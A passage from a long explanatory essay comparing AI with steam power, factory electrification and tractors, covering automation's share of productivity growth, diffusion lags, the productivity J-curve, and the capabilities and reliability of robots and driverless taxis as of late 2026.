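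The Corliss engine's more sophisticated valves delivered steady power and reduced fuel use. In Crafts's summary of their argument, this helped manufacturers cluster together and produce on a larger scale. A factory near a city could draw on more workers, suppliers and customers than one beside a remote waterfall.

Growth accounting credits steam with only part of this gain. The fuel saving counts as higher productivity in steam power, but the savings from a better location count as higher productivity in cloth or furniture making. Crafts doesn't try to measure these indirect gains. He thinks they were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had originally developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power. He thinks they may have been much larger afterward. The first Corliss engine in Britain dates from 1861. Including the indirect gains would probably make steam's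 contribution look even later than it does in the table.

A robot hand that worked in disorderly surroundings might have a similar effect. Today's industrial robots need orderly surroundings, which ties them to suitable factories much as water power tied mills to rivers. If a better hand let robots work on building sites, much of the gain would show up in construction productivity rather than in robot manufacturing.

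### What would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti consider how the whole American economy would have grown if firms could use machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, even as those machines improved at their actual rate. They estimate that private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its total factor productivity (TFP) growth between 1950 and 2023.

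A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes in later years, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Multiplying this by capital's average share of income, 35 percent, gives about 1.3 points a year. That is slightly more than the 1.2 percent TFP growth in the data, which leaves almost no growth to be explained by workers getting better at their own tasks.

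The boost lasts only as long as capital keeps its share of income. In a bakery where a machine kneads the dough and people do everything else, kneading might be a fifth of the total cost. Halving that cost lowers the total by a tenth. Once kneading is nearly free, halving its cost again saves almost nothing, and the bakery can lower its costs much further only by automating another task, such as shaping the loaves.

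American firms kept finding new tasks to automate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and capital's share of income rose to 42 percent. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, that share would have dropped to almost zero, and by then even very rapid improvement in the machines would have added hardly anything to growth.

The loss differs a lot between industries. If no more tasks had been automated after 1987, TFP growth over the next 30 years would have been 57 percent lower in motor vehicles, where robots took over spot-welding and spray-painting, but only 20 percent lower in computer manufacturing. In agriculture, even a freeze in 1950 would have reduced TFP growth by only 28 percent, partly because capital already received a large share of farm income.

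The 87 percent depends on σ, a measure of how easily tasks can replace one another, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. The loss falls to 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134 percent at σ = 0.5, which means TFP would have fallen. The loss grows because a higher σ changes how they interpret the historical data. It implies that machines improved 6.2 points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6, so the freeze removes much more progress. This outweighs the easier substitution between tasks, which might be expected to make the freeze less harmful.

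The estimate of how many tasks machines took over is a bigger weakness. Official statistics don't cover this, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do. They then had it estimate how far firms had automated each task in different years, and averaged the answers. They call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it to check for consistency. The published instructions for the car industry also include a request to consider the fraction of farms that have automated each task, presumably left over from the agriculture instructions.

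An error here could greatly change the result. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate of automation, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They don't report how much growth would then be lost under the freeze, but their formula would put the minimum loss at no more than about 5 percent. The true loss could still be much larger. The 87 percent is best read as an illustration of how much new uses can matter.

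The calculation also doesn't separate new inventions from the spread of old ones. A firm that bought a 1940s machine for the first time in 1960 would count as automating a new task. Jones and Tonetti also acknowledge that if firms couldn't have used machines for new tasks, engineers would have had different reasons to improve them.

Still, the same mechanism is one reason better AI would add less and less to output until machines could start doing the physical tasks.

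### Robots and information technology on the same scale

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that growing use of industrial robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. In an article for LSE, they put this at a sixth of all productivity growth in those countries, about the same as the contribution of nineteenth-century railroads.

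The next table compares this with Crafts's figures for steam and information technology, which here includes computers, software, semiconductors and telecommunications equipment.

| Technology | Where and when | Contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam at its peak | Britain, 1850–70 | 0.41 |
| Information technology | United States, 1973–95 | 0.74 |
| Information technology | United States, 1995–2000 | 1.84 |
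| Information technology | United States, 2000–06 | 1.12 |
| Industrial robots | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | 0.36 |

The robot figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, which come from multiplying income shares by growth rates. Graetz and Michaels instead estimated statistically how productivity changed in industries that adopted more robots. They used the kinds of task robots are good at to help separate the effect of robots from other causes. Their method can capture indirect gains, such as those from reorganising a factory around its robots, but it may also capture other advantages of the industries that bought them.

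A rough calculation suggests that ordinary growth accounting would give a much lower figure. Robots were just over 2 percent of capital, so if capital receives about a third of income, robots' share of income was about 0.7 percent. For capital deepening alone to add 0.36 points a year, the number of robots per worker would have had to grow by about 50 percent a year, or almost 300-fold in 14 years, which didn't happen. Better robots could explain some of the difference, but most of the 0.36 must come from indirect gains or errors in the estimate.

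Information technology had a larger effect than industrial robots partly because firms spent far more on it. Brookings' *Robots are infiltrating the growth statistics* notes that investment rates in information technology between 1995 and 2005 were five times those in industrial robots between 1993 and 2007. Information technology also improved much faster than steam. The cost of steam power fell by about seven eighths between 1760 and 1910, while computers improve by that much within a few years. Crafts calculates that by 2006 information technology had contributed about as much to American growth as steam did to British growth in 150 years.

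The gap between steam's and computers' contributions to growth is a little exaggerated. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that costs the same but runs twice as fast counts as cheaper. Crafts had no such prices for steam engines. He estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to information technology's contribution. Even without it, computers added more to annual growth in the 1970s and 1980s than steam ever did.

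### Whether robotics is to AI what railways were to steam

The comparison with railways is good in some respects. Steam power and AI both began in a narrow range of work. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any. AI has so far changed software and mathematics far more than building or nursing. Locomotives let steam power do work that stationary engines couldn't, and robots would let AI do work that software alone can't.

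Robots would need heavy investment, as railways did. Most of the railways' early contribution to growth came from the amount of equipment companies built. If the same is true of robots, their first large effect on growth will come from spending on factories and machines, and much of that effect won't count as a gain from the technology by Fogel's standard.

But AI could noticeably raise output before its main complement arrives, which Watt's engine hardly did. Steam engines earned about 0.1 percent of British income in the late eighteenth century, whereas cognitive work earns about a third of American income today. Even at σ = 0.3, AI without robots could raise output by up to 19 percent, while steam had added only about 1 percent to output per worker by 1830.

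The most important difference is that AI can help to invent the technologies it lacks. Steam engines helped to supply their own fuel by pumping water out of coal mines, but people had to design better boilers and work out why high pressure saved coal. Steam's largest contribution came about 80 years after Watt's patent. AI systems already do research in mathematics and write software, and could help engineers design and control robots.

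Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the industrial revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run even though productivity grew slowly at first. He considers this the most significant parallel with AI, which might also speed up progress by making research more productive.

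Even if automation helps with research, large economic gains may not come soon. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation produces new ideas, and the ideas lead to more automation. If machines improve as fast as they have across American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. The outcome depends mainly on how fast machines get better at the tasks people still do, many of which are physical.

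AI could also shorten some delays much more than others. High-pressure steam needed a theory of heat, which is the kind of thing AI might now supply quickly. But it also needed boilers that didn't burst, and steamships needed cheap steel. Likewise, a good design for a robot hand would still need testing, suitable materials and a factory.

If AI designs that robot hand, growth accounting will record most of the gain as investment in robots and higher productivity in the industries that make and use them. AI's contribution could look small in the statistics, as Watt's does in Crafts's figures, even if the robots would have arrived decades later without AI.

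## How long new technologies took to spread

If AI designs a good robot hand, factories and building sites will still need time to start using it. The delay between a technology first working and being widely used is called the diffusion lag. Steam engines took several decades to have much effect on the economy, and so did electric motors in American factories. The electric motor is the more useful comparison for robots because engineers at the time described what factories gained from motors and why many owners waited.

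### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a fault in the engine could stop the whole factory.

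American factories probably began to drive machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some factory owners began giving each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could then switch off one department while the others kept working, and they typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal. This saved them little money, because fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost.

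The largest gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order the work required and use cranes to move heavy parts. A broken motor stopped only one machine. Factories also became brighter and cleaner, and workers could control the speed of their machines more precisely. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These manufacturers were early adopters, so they may have had more to gain than most.

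Still, unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. The table uses Devine's figures for all American manufacturing, with both productivity measures set to 100 in 1899.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
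| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half the power, but output per hour had risen by only 12 percent in ten years. Over the next ten years it rose by 72 percent. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds a similar jump in manufacturing's total factor productivity, which had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Productivity growth then fell back to about 2 percent a year between 1929 and 1937, a period that includes the Great Depression.

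### Why factory owners waited

Many owners waited because their old factories still worked. David and Wright argue that replacing a serviceable plant designed for steam or water power was usually unprofitable. To get the full benefit of unit drive, an owner often needed a new building too, because the best layout was a long single storey. Many firms built such factories only in the 1920s, when investment conditions were good.

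The machines and the power supply also had to change. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their products for unit drive. Electricity from utilities was not yet widely available. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent. Small firms that couldn't afford a power plant could then use motors for the first time.

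Electrification was not the only cause of the surge of the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. Henry Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading. David and Wright attribute the surge to new technology combined with changes in the labour market.

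Wages could affect the spread of robots in a similar way. If manual wages rose by a third, as they do in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, more factory owners would find it worthwhile to rebuild around robots before their old factories wore out.

Later adopters can move faster. Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a country can copy a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, so catching up in electrification didn't bring as large a surge as in America. They suggest the American surge was larger because American firms had more experience of high wages and American high schools supplied more workers who could easily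 learn new routines.

### How tractors replaced horses one task at a time

Electric motors worked well long before most factories made full use of them. Much of the delay in adopting tractors, however, came from the machine itself, which at first could do only some of a farm's work. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) shows how much this limitation slowed adoption by comparing wheat and corn farms.

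The Fordson, which Ford launched in 1917, was the first commercially successful tractor. It could plough and help harvest grain, but it was too low to drive through rows of growing corn. A 1922 study found that ordinary tractors could do 77 percent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 percent of those for row crops such as corn. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the other tasks. Five or six horses could work the whole farm without a tractor, so a farmer who bought one could sell hardly any horses.

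International Harvester solved this problem in 1925 with the Farmall, which had adjustable wheels and more ground clearance. In 1921, the company's executives had voted to stop funding the project, but the president saved it with money set aside for special purposes. Tractors had spread first in wheat states such as North Dakota and Kansas, and in the 1930s they spread through corn states such as Iowa and Illinois. By Gross's estimate, the Midwest would have had about 26 percent more tractors in 1930 if they had spread as quickly in corn areas as in wheat areas.

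Other historians have blamed small farms and a lack of credit for the slow spread of tractors. Gross still finds the difference between wheat and corn areas after accounting for farm size, local finance and government relief. This is good evidence that the tractor's limits mattered, though it doesn't show that the other obstacles were unimportant.

Horses remained on farms long after the Farmall tractor arrived. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates that tractors supplied 11 percent of the horsepower on American farms in 1920, 40 percent in 1930, 65 percent in 1940 and 97 percent in 1960. In 1940, about four fifths of the farms that had a tractor also kept horses or mules. Meanwhile, better air filters made tractor engines last longer, and rubber tyres, introduced on new models in 1932, made tractors better at hauling and increased their pulling efficiency by as much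 as half in some uses.

The price of horses and their feed also depended on how many farmers bought tractors. As tractors reduced the demand for horses, the remaining horses could become cheaper to keep. Olmstead and Rhode think this helps explain why earlier studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors. If robots push down manual wages in the same way, employers will have less reason to buy more robots, which is the opposite of the effect high wages had in the 1920s.

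The corn farmer's problem could also slow the spread of robots. A robot that does 38 percent of the tasks on a building site may save little if the builder has to keep the same crew for the rest. Better robots might then have little effect on employment for years, until a robot can do enough tasks to replace a whole worker. Self-driving taxis avoid this problem where they can do the whole journey without a driver.

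### Whether lags have become shorter

Long delays were common for other technologies too. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in transport, communications, computing, healthcare, steel and electricity, using data from 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, but the standard deviation was 39 years, so the average is a poor guide to any single technology. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation, and differences between countries explained 18 percent.

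Newer technologies spread faster throughout the two centuries, so the trend began long before computers. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital and renewable energy technologies, in 139 countries. They found that the lag averaged 41 years overall and fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000.

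The fall in lags is probably real, but the figure for recent technologies may be too low. Something invented in 2005 can't yet have taken 50 years to reach a country, so the longest lags are still missing from the data. Digital products can spread through phones and networks people already have, so a 15-year lag for them doesn't imply that a robot able to repair pipes would spread as quickly.

These studies also measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, which can be much shorter than the time it takes to become widely used there. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies only 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. They note that Vietnam did not reach the 1980 American level of personal computer use until 1994. A country could import its first capable robots within months and still take decades to install enough of them to affect its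 economy.

### The productivity J-curve

Even when firms are adopting a technology quickly, productivity statistics may not show it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson asked why growth in American output per hour had slowed from 2.8 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.3 percent a year between 2005 and 2016, while AI was improving rapidly. They considered whether optimism about AI was mistaken, whether official statistics missed the gains, and whether a few firms were capturing or wasting them. They concluded that the most likely reason was delay, because firms need time to build up enough of a new technology and more time to find and make the other changes it requires.

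Many of these changes create intangible capital, such as new skills and better ways of organising work. Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 100 pumps a year. One year, 10 of them rearrange the factory around new equipment while the other 90 make 90 pumps. Measured output per worker falls by 10 percent, because the statistics count the 10 workers' time but not the value of the new layout. The next year, the layout lets 100 workers make 120 pumps. Part of this gain is a return on the earlier work, just as it would be if the factory had bought another machine. But the statistics don't count the layout as capital, so they record the whole gain as higher TFP.

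Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later called this the productivity J-curve, because the line on a chart dips before it rises.

Electrification seems to fit this pattern only in part. Output per unit of capital fell by 30 percent between 1879 and 1899, fell by 30 percent again between 1899 and 1919, and then recovered. Factories had few electric motors during the first period, so reorganisation for electricity can't explain the whole decline.

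The J-curve is also hard to test while it is happening. Weak productivity growth could mean that firms are making valuable changes that nobody counts, or that the technology isn't very useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that share prices already include some of the value of firms' intangible capital. But investors can be too optimistic, so high share prices don't prove that the investments will pay off.

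### Where AI stands in late 2026

People are adopting AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said that AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. The survey didn't measure how much of their work AI does. Some large firms use AI much more extensively for particular kinds of work, as Google does for its software.

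Falling prices help new technologies spread. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, faster than the price of electricity ever fell. The supply of AI workers is also growing quickly. The AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, using the most advanced models. The higher figure is about the size of the American workforce.

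Much current use of AI probably resembles the first stage of electrification. Someone who asks AI for a report that a colleague used to write has changed one step and left the rest of the office as it was, much as the Taftville mill kept its shafts and belts. A company that reorganised its work around AI might gain far more.

So far, the effect on national productivity looks modest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was above the average for 2005 to 2016, below the average for 1995 to 2004, and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

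The true figure may be a little higher. Epoch AI estimates that official statistics have understated American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. Correcting for this would bring productivity growth to about 2.4 percent. Unlike the J-curve, which involves investments that pay off later, this error concerns sales that have already happened.

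Building AI infrastructure also raises GDP, whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. Epoch AI calls it a leading driver of growth in private investment. This spending pays for buildings, cables and cooling systems, much of which people have to build or install by hand.

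These figures can't yet show whether a lack of robots is holding the economy back. With σ at 0.3, unlimited cognitive work could raise output by at most 19 percent if physical output stayed the same. Spread evenly over ten years, that gain would add almost 1.8 percentage points to growth each year. Even an economy with a severe physical bottleneck could therefore grow noticeably faster than the American economy does now until it neared that ceiling, so a few years of faster growth wouldn't prove that there was no bottleneck.

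Relative wages and prices would be better evidence. If physical work were becoming the scarce input, electricians' pay should rise relative to office workers' pay, and a growing share of spending should go to physical tasks. But data-centre construction alone could also raise electricians' pay.

The shape of an old adoption curve is also a poor basis for predicting AI's future. David and Wright noted that by the late 1980s computers had spread through the American economy about as far as electricity had through its factories by 1900. They warned against treating the resemblance as a forecast, because the outcome depended on decisions that people had yet to make. Productivity growth did speed up in the late 1990s, but only for about a decade.

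### Whether AI workers would spread faster than machines

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend largely on how people interpret the history of technology, and less on technical facts about AI. People can draw two very different lessons from electrification, for example.

One lesson is that long lags come from rebuilding the physical world and will happen again with robots. By 1901, about 18 years after factories first used electric motors, engineers reported large gains from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Unit drive took roughly another 20 years to become the most common system. AI might have shortened the first period by working out the best layout sooner. It would have shortened the second less, because owners were waiting for old plants to wear out and utilities were building power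 stations. Today's factories, hospitals and houses are designed for human bodies, and replacing or adapting them could take just as long.

Binder draws the opposite lesson, that AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. A company doesn't have to rebuild its office to hire an accountant, and an AI accountant can use the software the company already has. Generative AI has already spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. Once AI can do everything a remote worker can, it could also plan its own introduction.

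This argument is strong for cognitive work but weaker for physical work, because a company also has to obtain a robot body that suits the workplace. A robot that could use human tools and walk through ordinary doors would need fewer changes to the building, so companies might adopt it much as they would hire a skilled worker. A robot that needed a specially arranged factory would spread more like unit drive.

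Owners would have less reason to wait if robots were cheap enough to pay for themselves within months. Electricity offered factory owners a less obvious saving, because driving the machines accounted for less than a tenth of production costs and most of the benefit depended on reorganising the factory. A robot that could do a whole job would save a wage as soon as it started work, but one that could do only part of the job might save the employer as little as a Fordson saved the corn farmer.

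Binder also argues that a few years of diffusion would matter little compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, which could be 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the delay is a few years, but a delay as long as unit drive's would match the 20 years between those dates. Even a short delay could greatly affect a country that falls behind. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

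## What robots can do in late 2026

Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance, such as welding the same joint on one car frame after another. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, leaves these machines out because it counts a robot as autonomous only if it can perceive its surroundings, make decisions and act without human control. Autonomous robots that mainly travel are already in commercial use, delivering meals and carrying goods around warehouses, but most of those that have to handle objects are still in laboratories.

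### How a robot learns to use its arms

The newest general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, so it can distinguish a sponge from a plate. People then teleoperate robots, or control them remotely, through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and arm movements. Training adjusts the network until it assigns a high probability to the person's movements when given the same images and instruction.

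*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest model from Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company. The model, also called π0.7, plans 50 small steps at a time, which is one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and the model then plans again from new images. A simple controller drives each joint toward the position the model planned.

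Imitation works badly when demonstrations conflict. If half the operators reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, a model that averages them will knock the cup over. Ai and colleagues label each recorded demonstration with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions specify top quality, no mistakes and the pace of the faster recordings. The labels also make failed attempts useful for training, because the model learns that they are failures.

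Robots also practise by trial and error. This method, called reinforcement learning, makes the movements that led to success more likely. Physical Intelligence had earlier used it to train separate models to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. It then trained π0.7, a general model, on recordings of its earlier models at work, including these specialists. π0.7 did about as well as the specialists, and built more boxes and folded more laundry per hour. It did worse at all these tasks when the researchers left out the recordings of robots working on their own.

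The model that moves the arms has to react within a fraction of a second, so a slower model plans the job. In π0.7, the planner breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as opening the fridge door. Another model draws a picture of how the scene should look after the step, and redraws it at least every four seconds.

Google DeepMind splits the work in a similar way. Its planner also uses video to detect when something has happened, such as when a cup is full. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planner finds the right moment with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of just under a second.

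### Why training data is scarce

The web contains very little of what a robot needs to learn. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan. People already know how to do this but can't really put it into words. Robots therefore have to learn such skills from teleoperated demonstrations, and each hour of demonstration takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's.

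Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a rough calculation, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to read that much text. A thousand operators, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 375 years to record that many hours of robot demonstrations.

This exaggerates the problem in some ways. An hour of video contains far more detail than an hour of reading, and a robot doesn't need an example of everything it will ever do. Physical Intelligence first teaches its robots a broad range of basic skills, so that each new task needs little extra data. It collected less than nine hours of data for most of the household tasks it attempted in late 2025. A comparison model without the earlier robot training didn't succeed at any of them.

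Robots can also learn from other robots' data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company's π0.7 model folded T-shirts with an 80 percent success rate on a two-armed industrial robot for which it had no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task on that robot.

Such results are still unusual. Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations used robots trained for one task in one setting, and they warn against assuming a skill will carry over to new objects or places. In one video, a robot turned a key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock.

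### Current results

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its latest model for controlling robots, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable of this kind. Google DeepMind tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers, ready for the line. They succeeded 96 percent of the time (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026).

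This was a proof of concept. The Chinese report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that the company didn't disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. It also matters whether one success means one bracket or one full container. If a container holds ten brackets and the robot places each one correctly 96 percent of the time, about 66 percent of containers will be right. For 96 percent of containers to be right, the robot would have to place about 99.6 percent of the brackets correctly.

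Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three examples of large gains over an earlier model. Success rose from 0 to 93 percent at closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 percent at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0 to 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

The zeros are hard to interpret because Google DeepMind's previous model had already scored 32 percent on a dustpan task in July, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The November comparison must have used a different test, robot or baseline model. Success in the July tests also depended heavily on the hand. Robots with two-fingered grippers succeeded in 74 to 90 percent of attempts, depending on the task. Those with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew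 a light bulb, but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in and 44 percent of attempts to tie a rubbish bag. Engineers disagree about whether robots need humanlike hands.

Progress has been faster than some specialists expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list of household tasks such as using a key and hanging up a dress shirt. He thought at the time that home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Robots completed nearly all the tasks within three months. Holson writes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that this was a year and three months sooner than expected.

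Completing a task here means doing it once. Holson awards a medal for a single uncut video, in which the robot may take ten times as long as a person. Physical Intelligence's robots, which made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan, on average succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and got 72 percent of the way through a task. They couldn't hang up the dress shirt because their grippers were too wide to fit inside a sleeve, and they could peel an orange only with a tool, which is against the rules.

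Holson's second set is harder, partly because some of the tasks require speed or force. A robot must catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammer a nail flush with the wood, and put a cover on a duvet. It must also take a rubbish bag out of its bin, carry it through a door and down some steps, and wheel the outdoor bin to the kerb. π0.7 can replace the bag in a bin, which is only a small part of that job. Holson compares the dexterity of today's robots to a three-year-old's and their patience to a computer's.

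### How reliable a robot has to be

A robot on a production line may repeat the same action hundreds of times an hour, so even a 96 percent success rate can mean many failures. The next table assumes 300 actions an hour. The last column also assumes that each failure takes a person one minute to fix remotely, and that failures never happen at the same time.

| Success rate per action | Failures per hour | Chance that 100 actions in a row succeed | Robots one person could look after |
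|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 12 | 2% | 5 |
| 99% | 3 | 37% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 90% | 200 |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 99% | 2,000 |

A robot that attempts a task every 12 seconds fails about once every five minutes at a 96 percent success rate and about once every three hours at 99.9 percent. Raising the success rate from 96 to 99.9 percent may be much harder than reaching 96 percent, because the remaining failures come from many rare situations that the training data hardly covers.

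The cost of helping a robot depends on how long each failure takes to fix. If someone has to walk to the machine and spend ten minutes there each time, a robot that fails 12 times an hour would keep two people busy full time, and the employer would be better off without the robot.

Long jobs are harder still. A robot that does each step correctly 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. This helps explain why robots can handle thousands of kinds of objects in a warehouse, where each pick is a separate short task, but can't yet assemble a wardrobe.

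A robot that recovers from its own mistakes can do much better than these figures. Suppose a robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time notices every failure and tries once more, with the same chance of success. Its failures would drop from 12 an hour to about one every two hours. For the job with 100 steps, one retry per step would raise the chance of finishing from 37 to 99 percent, the same gain as cutting each step's failure rate a hundredfold.

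A robot has to detect a failure before it can retry. If the bracket-picking robot misses one failure in ten, it leaves about 1.6 errors an hour after its retries, 1.2 of them undetected. The undetected errors are worse, since a missing bracket may go unnoticed until a worker needs it further down the line. A planner that can detect from video whether a step succeeded is therefore useful.

Retries also help only if the first attempt did no damage. A robot that drops a bracket can pick it up again, but if it drops an egg, the egg breaks. And if a bracket is wedged in the corner of a bin, the second attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

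Companies can use unreliable robots today if people can take over remotely. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes robots made by the company Ultra that pack customers' orders in American warehouses. One of them worked a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people controlled it for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Autonomy is a different measure from the 96 percent at Mercedes-Benz, since a person may take over before a failure or spend several minutes fixing one. The remote workers' corrections also become training data for the next model.

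Rivière and Denain found that robots are also slow, typically taking 3 to 10 times as long as people. Because a robot can work 20 hours a day, they don't consider this the main obstacle. At three times a person's time per task, such a robot does nearly seven hours' worth of human work a day, just under one shift. At ten times, it does only two hours' worth. That might be fine for folding laundry in an empty house, but on a production line a slow robot would hold up the other steps.

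### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are the most advanced example of machines that work among the public without a person in control. Google began its self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, in 2009. In 2015 one of its cars took a blind man through the streets of Austin with nobody else on board. Waymo launched a paid service in Phoenix in 2018, mostly with an employee behind the wheel, and opened fully driverless rides to the public there in 2020. A public driverless service in one city therefore came five years after the first ride without a driver and 11 years after the project began. By 2026 Waymo operated in more than ten American cities, and its taxis had driven hundreds of millions of kilometres.

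Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record. The company's researchers compared the cars' first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with the records of human drivers in the same areas. They estimated that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The first figure is uncertain because serious crashes are rare, and both deserve some caution because they come from the company itself. Deaths are much harder to compare because US road crashes kill only about one person per 80 million miles driven. A company therefore needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars kill fewer people.

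Driverless cars also need to recover safely when something goes wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi had little chance of avoiding her. It hit her and stopped, but its software misinterpreted what had happened, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

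Waymo's cars still depend on remote staff for advice in unusual situations. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark, and so many cars requested help at once that some blocked streets while they waited. A small support team works well when cars need help one at a time, but not when a single event causes hundreds of requests.

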